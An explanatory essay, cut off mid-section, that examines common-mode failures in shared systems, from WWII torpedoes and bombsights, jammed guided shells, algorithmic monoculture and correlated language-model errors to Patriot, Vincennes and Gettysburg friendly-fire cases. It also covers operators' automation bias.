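It is hard to say how many ships escaped because of these faults. US submarines fired 1,442 torpedoes in the Pacific in 1942 and claimed 211 sinkings, according to Defense Media Network, but Japanese records later supported only 109. That is about 13 torpedoes for each ship sunk, but many would have missed even without the faults. Records from the time were also misleading. A mid-1943 report listed nine contact-exploder failures among more than 1,800 torpedoes fired, but that figure was wrong, according to the Bureau's own history.

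The British and German navies also built magnetic exploders whose performance depended on latitude, and the Germans had defective depth control and contact exploders too. Separate groups of engineers working on the same problem made much the same mistakes, so one obstinate bureau can't explain all of these failures.

### The Norden bombsight

The Norden bombsight, which American heavy bombers carried in the Second World War, was a mechanical computer with a telescope. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Norden M-9 Bombsight*, the bombardier entered the wind direction, airspeed and altitude, and the sight worked out the drift and the aiming point. Linked to the autopilot, it allowed more accurate bombing than anything before it, and newspapers reported that it could put a bomb in a pickle barrel.

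The training standard was more modest. Students could advance only if their practice bombs fell within 230 feet of the target on average, from 12,000 feet, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Bombing as a Manpower Problem*. If errors grow in proportion to height, that standard equals about 380 to 460 feet at the 20,000 to 24,000 feet from which American crews bombed occupied Europe. The wartime planning paper *AWPD 42 Tab C* gives average errors in early combat of between 390 and 2,890 feet. The smallest of these is about what the training standard implies, and the largest is six or seven times as great.

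Several conditions had changed at once. The sight was optical, so when cloud hid the target, the bombardier had to use a much cruder method, such as radar, or not bomb at all. Anti-aircraft fire drove the bombers higher and discouraged pilots from flying the long steady approach that the sight needed. Wind mattered more at height because bombs fell for longer. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb takes about 35 seconds to fall from 20,000 feet. If the bombardier's figure for the wind along his track is wrong by 5 metres a second, every bomb lands about 175 metres from where it should.

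Air Force Magazine (2008) gives an average bombing error of 1,200 feet for 1943, with 16 per cent of bombs landing within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. A simple bell-shaped scatter around the target with that average error would put about 42 per cent within 1,000 feet. The average makes the bombing look more accurate than it was, perhaps because it leaves out the wildest misses or because whole loads fell together far from the target.

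During 1943 the Eighth Air Force, which flew from England, increasingly had whole formations bomb on one leader. The lead bombardier aimed, and the others released when they saw his bombs go. Bombers had to fly close together to defend themselves against fighters, so they could not each steer to aim separately, and the best crew could do the aiming for everyone. But this replaced a dozen or more separate attempts with one. If the leader chose the wrong factory or used the wrong wind estimate, the whole formation repeated his error. On 24 July 1944, over Normandy, a lead bombardier struggling with a jammed release accidentally dropped part of his load, and the aircraft behind him, as trained, released their bombs too, which fell on American troops.

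Average accuracy nevertheless improved a great deal. *An Eighth Air Force Bombardier Looks Back at Operations Analysis* reports that less than 15 per cent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet in October 1942 and more than 60 per cent in October 1944. Bombing on the leader probably helped, as did practice, escort fighters and the work of the analysts. It replaced many independent errors with fewer, larger ones, which seems to have been better on average. Most of what changed over those two years was the way crews used the sight, and they still could not aim it through cloud.

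B-29 bombers began daylight attacks on Japan from around 30,000 feet in November 1944 and ran into the jet stream, a narrow band of very fast wind that forecasters barely understood. Tailwinds of more than 100 knots carried the bombers across the target faster than crews could aim. On the first raid against Tokyo, only 24 of the 111 aircraft that set out bombed the engine factory they were sent to destroy. After about three months of poor results, commanders largely gave up high-altitude precision bombing and burned Japanese cities from low level at night. The wind was not the only reason for the change, but the failure of precision bombing led to far less discriminate attacks.

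### Guided shells in Ukraine

The Excalibur is a 155-millimetre artillery shell that steers itself using signals from GPS satellites. In 2014, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, reported that the newest version was 97 per cent reliable in its operational test, against a requirement of 90 per cent, and accurate to within 10 metres. Ukraine received Excalibur shells after the Russian invasion of 2022, and at first they worked well. Then Russian forces placed jammers, which interfere with satellite signals, along the front.

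Confidential Ukrainian reports covered nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023. According to the Kyiv Post, they showed the hit rate falling from 55 per cent in January to 6 per cent in August. On average, a crew needed about two shells per hit in January and about 17 in August.

The size of the fall is better established than its speed. Isegoria's *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024) quotes Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation in Washington, telling Congress that the rate fell from 70 per cent to 6 per cent in six weeks. The Ukrainian figures show a similar fall over seven months. Patt's number may describe one part of the front, or a different starting date. The Ukrainian data for the later months are also incomplete, and August was in the middle of a counteroffensive, when crews may have been firing at harder targets. Still,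 TurDef's *U.S. Weapons Lose Effectiveness Against Russian Jamming* reports that the Ukrainian evaluation relied on direct observation of the shells and attributed the decline to jamming.

At 97 per cent reliability, about one shell in thirty has a fault of its own, and the crew fires another. If jamming is the problem, the next shell will probably do no better, because it depends on the same signal. The same applies to other weapons that depend on that signal. The Japan Times (2024) reports that the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb also became less effective, and the Sun Journal reports similar trouble with guided rockets.

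Ukrainian crews could see where their shells fell, so they noticed this failure within months and stopped using Excalibur. The United States stopped sending the shells around the end of 2023. The manufacturer issued a remedy for JDAMs, which are guided bombs dropped from aircraft. The published monthly figures for Excalibur end in August 2023, so they can't show whether later changes restored any of its accuracy.

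Russian forces adapted to the guided shells because the shells worked, much as bomber pilots stopped flying straight once guns became good at hitting aircraft that did. The Earth's magnetic field, which the American torpedo relied on, did not change in response to the weapon. Patt estimates that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks before countermeasures appear. This is one expert's generalisation, but if it is even roughly right, a test record can go out of date before most armies can retrain their crews.

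### Many users, one model

Software can create the same dependence on a much larger scale, because a copy costs almost nothing. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, like a region that plants a single crop. The obvious danger is that one shock could make all their decisions fail together, as one disease can kill the whole crop. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even without a shock.

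In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes the best remaining candidate on its list. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, at some level of accuracy both firms rationally choose the algorithm even though both would do better on average if neither used it.

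For example, suppose two firms hire in turn from ten candidates, one of whom is outstanding. Each firm ranks her first 50 per cent of the time using its own judgement, and the algorithm ranks her first 65 per cent of the time. When a ranking doesn't put her first, she is equally likely to be in any of the other nine places. If both firms use their own judgement, one of them hires her about 75 times in 100, because the second firm makes its own ranking. If both use the algorithm, one of them hires her only about 69 times in 100, because when the first firm doesn't hire her, the second hires the next candidate on the same list, who is usually someone else.

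Yet neither firm gains by going back to its own judgement. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm gets her 34.4 per cent of the time by using it too and 33.9 per cent by judging for itself. If the rival uses its own judgement, the algorithm's advantage is larger. So both firms adopt the algorithm and each gets her 34.4 per cent of the time, although each would get her 37.7 per cent of the time if both used their own judgement.

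This is a model of hiring, where two firms can't employ the same person, so it doesn't apply directly to aids that classify radar contacts or buildings. But a second opinion formed independently of the first is still valuable when using those aids. Users might hope to get one from a different company's language model.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how independent such models are. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer to the questions that both got wrong. The average was 60 per cent on the first leaderboard, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked at random among the wrong options. On the second, the average was 42 per cent, compared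 with 13 per cent for random picks.

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when different companies made them. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong answer on more than 99.8 per cent of the questions that both missed.

Random choice is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and independent people would also tend to choose them. If the answer key contains mistakes, good models will agree on the right answer and the researchers will count it as a shared error, which could explain part of the pattern among the most accurate models. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong at the same time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026)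 proposes a measure that includes this, by counting identical wrong answers as a share of all the cases in which at least one model is wrong.

Developers often use one language model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that the grader overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Newport's depth recorder similarly failed to reveal the torpedoes' depth error because it had the same error.

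Voting among models can be less accurate than expected for a similar reason. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote of 15 models on questions about Colombian law. The majority was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. On 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model had the right answer, but the models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. Correlated errors are probably not the whole explanation, since a simple vote also gives weak models the same weight as strong ones.

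### Is a shared component easier to fix?

Defenders of shared systems reply that one widely used component gets more scrutiny than many obscure ones, and that one fix repairs every copy. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, argues that one operating system run by experts is far more secure than two run by people who know less. He adds that two systems provide little diversity compared with the hundreds of potato varieties that protect South American farmers. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, forcing organisations to mix operating systems could make them less reliable, because the systems may not work together.

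Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that the case for many separate algorithms usually assumes that they err independently, which neither people nor programs do. In their hiring simulations, a single algorithm that averaged many independent estimates did slightly better than the same estimates used separately, and both did better than a single estimate that everyone shared. They doubt that building such a combined algorithm would be practical. They also suggest that monoculture may make faults easier to find and remove, since every outcome traces back to one ranking.

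*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) shows that, in models like Kleinberg and Raghavan's, the total quality of the hires is at least half of the best achievable, even when every firm chooses its source of advice selfishly. The paper presents this as reassuring, and for hiring it may be. But a guarantee of half would be too weak for an air defence crew, and the result covers ordinary ranking errors, not a shock that makes the shared algorithm fail for everybody.

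The torpedoes support part of the defenders' case. Because every Mark 14 had the same depth error, one notice in August 1942 let every crew correct for it. But uniformity did not help the Navy find the error sooner. The Bureau spent months blaming the crews for the misses, even though they had fired hundreds of torpedoes with the same fault. In terms of the harm rule, when a component is shared, people use a faulty design at a higher rate and repair it faster, but how soon they detect the fault depends on whether somebody checks the results against an independent measure.

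A shared update channel can spread faults as well as repairs. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a defective update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew it within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days in some organisations. To defend against deliberate attacks, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (Birman and Schneider, 2009) recommends that everyone run the same software but that a program automatically vary each copy, so that an attack on one may not work on the next. This keeps the savings of a common system, but it would not have helped with the Mark 14, because the fault was in the design that every copy shared.

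Finally, users can repair a shared component only if they control it. The Navy could change its torpedoes because it owned them. An artillery crew controls neither the satellite signal nor the enemy's jammers, so it has to wait for a new shell or use an older one that needs no signal.

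## Why have automated air defences fired on friendly and civilian aircraft?

An air-defence missile that works perfectly can do more harm than a jammed shell or a faulty torpedo, which usually just misses. The missile destroys whatever its computer and crew have selected, and they have sometimes selected a friendly aircraft or an airliner. At night or at long range nobody can see the target, so the crew depends on what the computer infers from radar echoes and radio replies.

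### From echo to engagement

A radar transmits a pulse and measures an object's distance by how long the echo takes to return. The direction of the beam gives the object's bearing and elevation. Each detection, called a plot, fixes one position. The computer links successive plots into a track and calculates the object's speed, heading and height from the changes between them.

To link plots correctly, the computer predicts where the object will be at the next detection. It then processes only echoes from a small region around that point, which Patriot's engineers call the range gate. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a review by the US Congress's audit office, describes how this worked against Scuds, the ballistic missiles Iraq fired in 1991. When the radar detected an object that resembled a Scud, the computer calculated where a Scud would be a moment later. If an object then appeared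 inside the gate, the software treated it as a confirmed Scud.

The computer classifies a track by comparing its speed, height and path with stored rules. A ballistic missile falls very fast along a steep arc, while an aircraft usually flies more slowly and closer to level. An anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's transmissions, heads straight for the radar. These descriptions overlap, because an aircraft descending towards a runway near a Patriot battery can have much the same path as a missile diving at the battery.

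Crews also have a separate check, identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery or ship sends a coded radio challenge, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft replies with the right code. A correct reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because transponders break and airliners do not carry military codes.

The computer then recommends an engagement, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, or starts one itself, as in its automatic mode. Hawley thinks the main problem with the automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing. Once a crew has switched it on, they have few chances to influence how the engagement proceeds.

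### Four thousand friendly aircraft for every missile

Suppose a classifier detects 99 per cent of enemy missiles and mislabels 0.1 per cent of friendly aircraft as missiles. If there are *k* friendly aircraft for every missile, the share of its alarms that are correct is 0.99/(0.99 + 0.001*k*).

| Friendly aircraft per missile | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 91% |
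| 1,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 20% |

If an air defence system mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, an alarm is almost certainly right when missiles and friendly aircraft are equally common. When friendly aircraft outnumber missiles 4,000 to 1, the same system raises about four false alarms for every missile, so only one alarm in five is right. To make 99 alarms in 100 right at that ratio, its designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to one in 400,000.

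The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed how the Patriot air defence system performed during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. That is about 4,600 sorties per missile, which the Board gives as 4,000 to 1. About 60 Patriot batteries were in the region, so there were millions of occasions when a battery might observe a friendly aircraft. The Board concluded that even a very unlikely failure could lead to a shootdown.

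A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose identification friend or foe (IFF) fails to clear one friendly aircraft in 100, for reasons unrelated to the classifier. With 4,000 friendly aircraft for every missile, the classifier produces four false alarms per missile, and IFF cuts this to 0.04. About 96 per cent of the remaining alarms are then for real missiles. If the two checks fail for the same reason, most of this benefit disappears.

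### Patriot and the clock at Dhahran

Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, which was designed to operate at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly there, so *k* was effectively zero, and planners of a nuclear war would have tolerated a very high risk of error anyway. According to Hawley, the developers included the automatic mode in Patriot because it was available and might prove useful in some Cold War emergencies.

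The Army designed Patriot to defend against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2 in Europe, and expected each battery to operate for only a few hours in one place. In the 1991 Gulf War, batteries instead stayed in fixed positions for days and defended against Scuds, which flew at about Mach 5. On 25 February, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage a Scud that hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. A specific arithmetic error caused this failure, which was a missed target rather than a mistaken shot.

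Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To predict a Scud's position, the software had to convert this count into seconds, which meant multiplying it by one tenth. A tenth has no exact value in binary, just as a third has none in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut it off slightly short. The converted time was therefore too small by about one part in a million. This error grew for as long as the computer ran, and it shifted the range gate away from the Scud, as GAO set out in a table:

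| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

A steady clock error would normally cancel out, because the prediction depends on the time between two detections. The computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that this error did not cancel because an earlier update had made the conversion more precise in only some parts of the program. The program was therefore comparing a corrected time with an uncorrected one.

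The Army had the information it needed two weeks before the attack. On 11 February, Israeli users reported that the gate shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, which would take about 20 hours at that rate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Army officials confirmed the error and corrected the software, but they assumed that other crews did not run their systems for as long as the Israelis did. They never calculated how long Patriot could run before it lost the ability to track a Scud. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Restarting the system every few hours would have reset the clock, and each restart took 60 to 90 seconds.

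Officials released the corrected software on 16 February. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991) describes Army documents showing that the software arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February, the day before the attack. According to GAO, it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after. The Israelis had found the drift because they attached data recorders to their batteries. American commanders had decided against recorders, fearing they might cause a shutdown.

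Despite Dhahran, the Army came out of the war with great confidence in Patriot. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) reports that later analysis cut the estimated share of Scuds destroyed from 40 to 50 per cent to between 5 and 10 per cent. Anecdotal reports also suggested that Patriot had come close to firing on friendly aircraft in automatic mode. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that later field tests produced more misclassified tracks. Developers never fully corrected the problem, and crews' training did not cover it. The prevailing culture instead emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

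### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As the second descended, a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile flying straight at the battery. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen on board.

The RAF's board of inquiry found that the criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad because they had to cover missiles from all over the world, according to *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013). The board thought the Army should have narrowed them to the threats it expected in Iraq.

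Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and long-standing critic of Patriot, told The Register that this did not explain enough. He said the only anti-radiation missile in the region was the American HARM, which flies at about Mach 2, while the Tornado was flying at Mach 0.8 or less. A classifier that used speed sensibly should have distinguished the two. If Postol was right that Iraq had no such missiles, every alarm for an enemy anti-radiation missile in the war was false, however accurate the classifier was.

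Coalition aircraft could identify themselves through an encrypted form of IFF, Mode 4, or a simpler one, Mode 1. There is no evidence that the Tornado's Mode 4 transponder replied to anyone during the mission. The board thought that the transponder's power supply had probably failed without any warning in the cockpit. The battery could not use Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had no data link to its headquarters and could not see the wider air picture. The board concluded that the missing link had probably also made the Mode 1 codes hard to get.

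The crew challenged the Tornado by IFF before firing and got no answer. This told them little new, because the lack of an IFF reply was already one of the criteria the computer used to classify the track as a missile, although it may have seemed like independent confirmation.

The board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Hawley puts the decision time at less than ten seconds, though the two figures may start from different moments. The difference matters because a crew can use a minute to ask another unit what it sees, but can do very little in ten seconds. Postol inferred from the RAF's report that the battery's data recorder was not running. If so, nobody can establish the timing with much confidence.

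### The F/A-18

After the Tornado incident, Patriot units put their launchers on standby so that they could leave the system in automatic mode without it firing, and commanders would get a second look before any engagement. On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director, in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready."

According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for an engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so returning a launcher to ready status was enough to make it fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

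The ballistic missile track was false and came from electromagnetic interference with the radar. An interceptor of this type uses its own seeker to find the target at the end of its flight. This one found a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In other accounts, including Hawley's own from 2007, the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The remedy depends on which version is right, because better rules for telling aircraft from missiles may not remove a track caused by interference. In both versions, the standby arrangement was a poor safeguard because the same action prepared the weapon and released it.

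An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought this judgment relied on hindsight, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and two, or 18 per cent, destroyed friendly aircraft. That is one mistaken shootdown for about every 20,000 flights, which is about twenty times better than the classifier in the earlier example. Mistakes were still a large share of engagements because there were so few real missiles to shoot at.

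These figures exclude false alarms on which nobody fired. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with a Patriot unit, said operators saw false missile tracks, some of which were American aircraft and some of which matched no real object. The Register quotes his account of a manufacturer's technician bursting into a command post and shouting "Don't shoot!"

### What changed afterwards

The Air Force had operational control of Patriot units, and its first change after the F/A-18 was shot down was to withdraw their authority to fire, even in self-defence. The units then needed specific approval for each shot, but a ballistic missile often arrives before approval can be given. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, and that luckily no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

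Engineers later replaced the standby arrangement with a setting called Weapon Safe. Hawley explains in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) that it has the same effect as standby, but operators must explicitly consent to each engagement. Getting the launchers ready therefore no longer implies permission to fire.

The Army also tried a Fire Coordination Center at battalion level, where a larger team with more information would take over firing decisions from two people in a van. When it tested the centre with new software in 2006, mistaken shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", according to Hawley. He thought the test crews were too poorly trained for the results to show whether the centre itself was a good idea. The Army has since added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and now teaches crews how to question the computer's classification.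 Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, but it put other problems first. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly in the war and in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled by the lack of resolve to fix it. The Board also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. These reduce the number of friendly aircraft that a battery might mistake for missiles, which makes its alarms more reliable without changing the classifier.

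### USS Vincennes

In the Patriot shootdowns, the computer gave the crew a false track or a wrong label, and they accepted it. In 1988, by contrast, a ship's crew shot down an airliner that their system was tracking correctly.

The cruiser USS *Vincennes* had Aegis, a US Navy system that combines radar, computers and missile control. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The airport also served military aircraft, and the crew mistook the Airbus airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, the crew fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board.

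The Navy's investigators compared the crew's statements with the data that Aegis had recorded:

| | What Aegis recorded | What key members of the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily, at about 12,000 feet | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Accelerating, at about 450 knots |
| IFF | A Mode 3 code, as civil aircraft use | A Mode 2 code, which they associated with F-14s |

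The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread it. The Mode 2 code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator had apparently left the IFF equipment pointed at the airfield while the airliner flew away. The Defense Secretary approved the findings, with later reviewers' changes, in August.

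The system's design contributed too. The large tactical displays did not show the aircraft's height. The crew had to read it as a number on a small separate screen and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

A more automated system might still have fired on the airliner, even though it would have used the right height and speed. The aircraft had taken off from a partly military airfield, was heading roughly towards the ship and did not answer radio warnings, so it might have met a set of rules broad enough to identify an attacking fighter.

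### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Both airmen in the first jet ejected before the missile hit it. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the second jet. The crew had also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation.

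The carrier's aircraft had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Navy expected. The cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier. They tagged the returning jets as "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

Several systems that could have corrected them were faulty or limited. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' finding that the ship's IFF suffered frequent intermittent faults, including out-of-date returns. Link 16, the data network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before firing. A radar aircraft overhead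 also had equipment problems.

The crew of *Vincennes* misread correct data, whereas the crew of *Gettysburg* did not know that much of their data was missing. The people on watch believed that IFF and Link 16 were working, so the absence of a friendly signal seemed to be evidence that an aircraft was not friendly. Breaking Defense reports that the investigators also criticised over-reliance on the accuracy of information from the ship's technology.

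The investigators nevertheless mostly blamed the captain, whom the Navy relieved of command a few weeks later. They judged his decision wrong given all the information available to him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a lack of training with the rest of the group, poor cohesion, and a crew that did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough. The cruiser was in charge of the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had not helped plan the strike.

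People outside the ship noticed the error. The carrier group's legal officer saw friendly tracks where the screen had shown a missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The watch officer responsible didn't order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute, so a quicker order might have come too late for the second jet, but until the order came the ship could have fired a third.

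The Navy later found that the fault in how IFF worked with other systems affected ships across the fleet. It has spent more than $55 million since the shootdown correcting Aegis software. Over 30 of its warships had been in sustained combat in the region, so this was another common-mode fault that many users had but few had recognised.

### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US Air Force F-15Es. All six airmen ejected and survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), the US military's first statement, attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could easily suggest ground-based missiles. A day later, unnamed sources said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* that investigators suspected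 at least one Kuwaiti fighter and no longer favoured the theory of fire from the ground.

If this is right, one or a few pilots destroyed more friendly aircraft in one morning than Patriot did in the whole invasion of Iraq. A former American fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. He found the incident perplexing because pilots are trained to challenge an aircraft by IFF and, if it does not reply, to look at it. The Kuwaitis were under attack from Iranian missiles, drones and aircraft, and an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

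This reporting is early and anonymous, with no information on whether the F-15s' transponders were on, and the incident is still under investigation. Fighter pilots also rely on radar and IFF, so the case is not a pure test of human judgement. A better-established example is from the 2003 war. Two days after the Tornado incident, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting him, assumed it was Iraqi, and fired a missile at a US Patriot battery. Taking the computer out of the firing decision therefore does not remove this kind of error.

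### When automatic fire is the better choice

The Defense Science Board reports that in 2003 Patriot units also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It counts eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused any damage or deaths. The Iraqi missiles were easier targets in some ways because they were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, but their short range made them harder targets in other ways.

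Automation is most useful against a salvo. A Scud travelling at Mach 5 covers 100 kilometres in about a minute. If a crew detects 20 of them at that distance and needs ten seconds to examine each track, it can examine six before the first missiles arrive. A computer can process all 20 at once. Alarms are also most reliable in a heavy attack, when the crew has the least time to check them, because missiles may equal or outnumber friendly aircraft in the area. At that ratio, the classifier in the earlier example is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

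There is a case for firing on alarms that are probably false. Suppose an interception saves *M* lives on average, a mistaken shot kills *F* people, and an alarm has a probability *p* of being right. Firing then saves more lives than it takes, on average, if *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*. If one alarm in five is right and a mistaken shot would kill a crew of two, an interception must save more than eight lives on average. The Scud that hit Dhahran killed 28 people, although many missiles kill nobody.

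Firing requires more certainty when the target could be an airliner. In 1987, the year before *Vincennes* fired on Flight 655, an Iraqi attack on the frigate USS *Stark* killed 37 sailors. If firing on a real attacker would prevent a loss of that size, but firing on an airliner would kill 290 passengers and crew, then firing saves lives on average only if the alarm is at least 89 per cent likely to be right.

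This calculation compares firing with never firing, but crews can often wait. If the RAF's board was right about the Tornado, waiting would probably have saved it. Against a ballistic missile, the same delay could lose the only chance to intercept.

A single setting for the whole system is therefore a poor fit when both kinds of target are present. Because the Defense Science Board expected future wars to require Patriot to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time, it wanted operators to have more control over the system's major actions. *Gettysburg*'s crew faced both in the Red Sea, where Houthi missiles and the carrier's returning jets came towards the ships on the same night.

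## Why do operators often miss the aid's errors?

The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 could have overruled their computer. Armed forces and airlines keep people in charge of automated aids largely to catch the aids' mistakes. To do this, operators must notice errors, often within seconds, in the output of a machine that is nearly always right. Psychologists have tested this ability since the 1940s and found that people are bad at it and can become worse at it as the aid improves.

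### Automation bias, complacency and vigilance

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, an operator follows an aid's wrong advice despite evidence against it. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the aid gave no alert. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in 1999, using students in a simulated cockpit. Students who watched the gauges without help responded to 97 per cent of the events. Students who had a computer to alert them responded to only 59 per cent of the same events when it gave no alert. When the computer recommended a wrong action, about 65 per cent of them took it, even though the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right.

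Complacency is the habit of checking an aid less often than its error rate justifies. It can go unnoticed for months because it does harm only when the aid is wrong and nobody checks. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simple simulator while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and step in whenever the system missed one. The volunteers caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82 per cent when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Volunteers who only had to watch the engine also did well, so complacency seems to depend partly on how busy people divide their attention.

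Operators of a very reliable aid also get little practice at catching errors. If an aid is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and an operator reviews 20 outputs a shift, she will encounter an error about once every 50 shifts. In the other 49 shifts, checking the outputs takes effort but doesn't change the result.

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something rare, fades even without an aid. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report occasional double steps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for a study of Patriot crews after the 2003 shootdowns, described their job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

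Part of the panic comes from lost situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Operators who track each aircraft by hand build this picture as they work. If a computer does the tracking, they have to build it from the display after something has gone wrong, in the same minute they must decide what to do. Hawley reports considerable evidence that operators who have been out of direct control are slower to notice an abnormal situation and slower to act on it. They also lose skill over time. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compare this loss to what satellite navigation has done to most people's ability to find their own way.

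### Aids that recommend a choice

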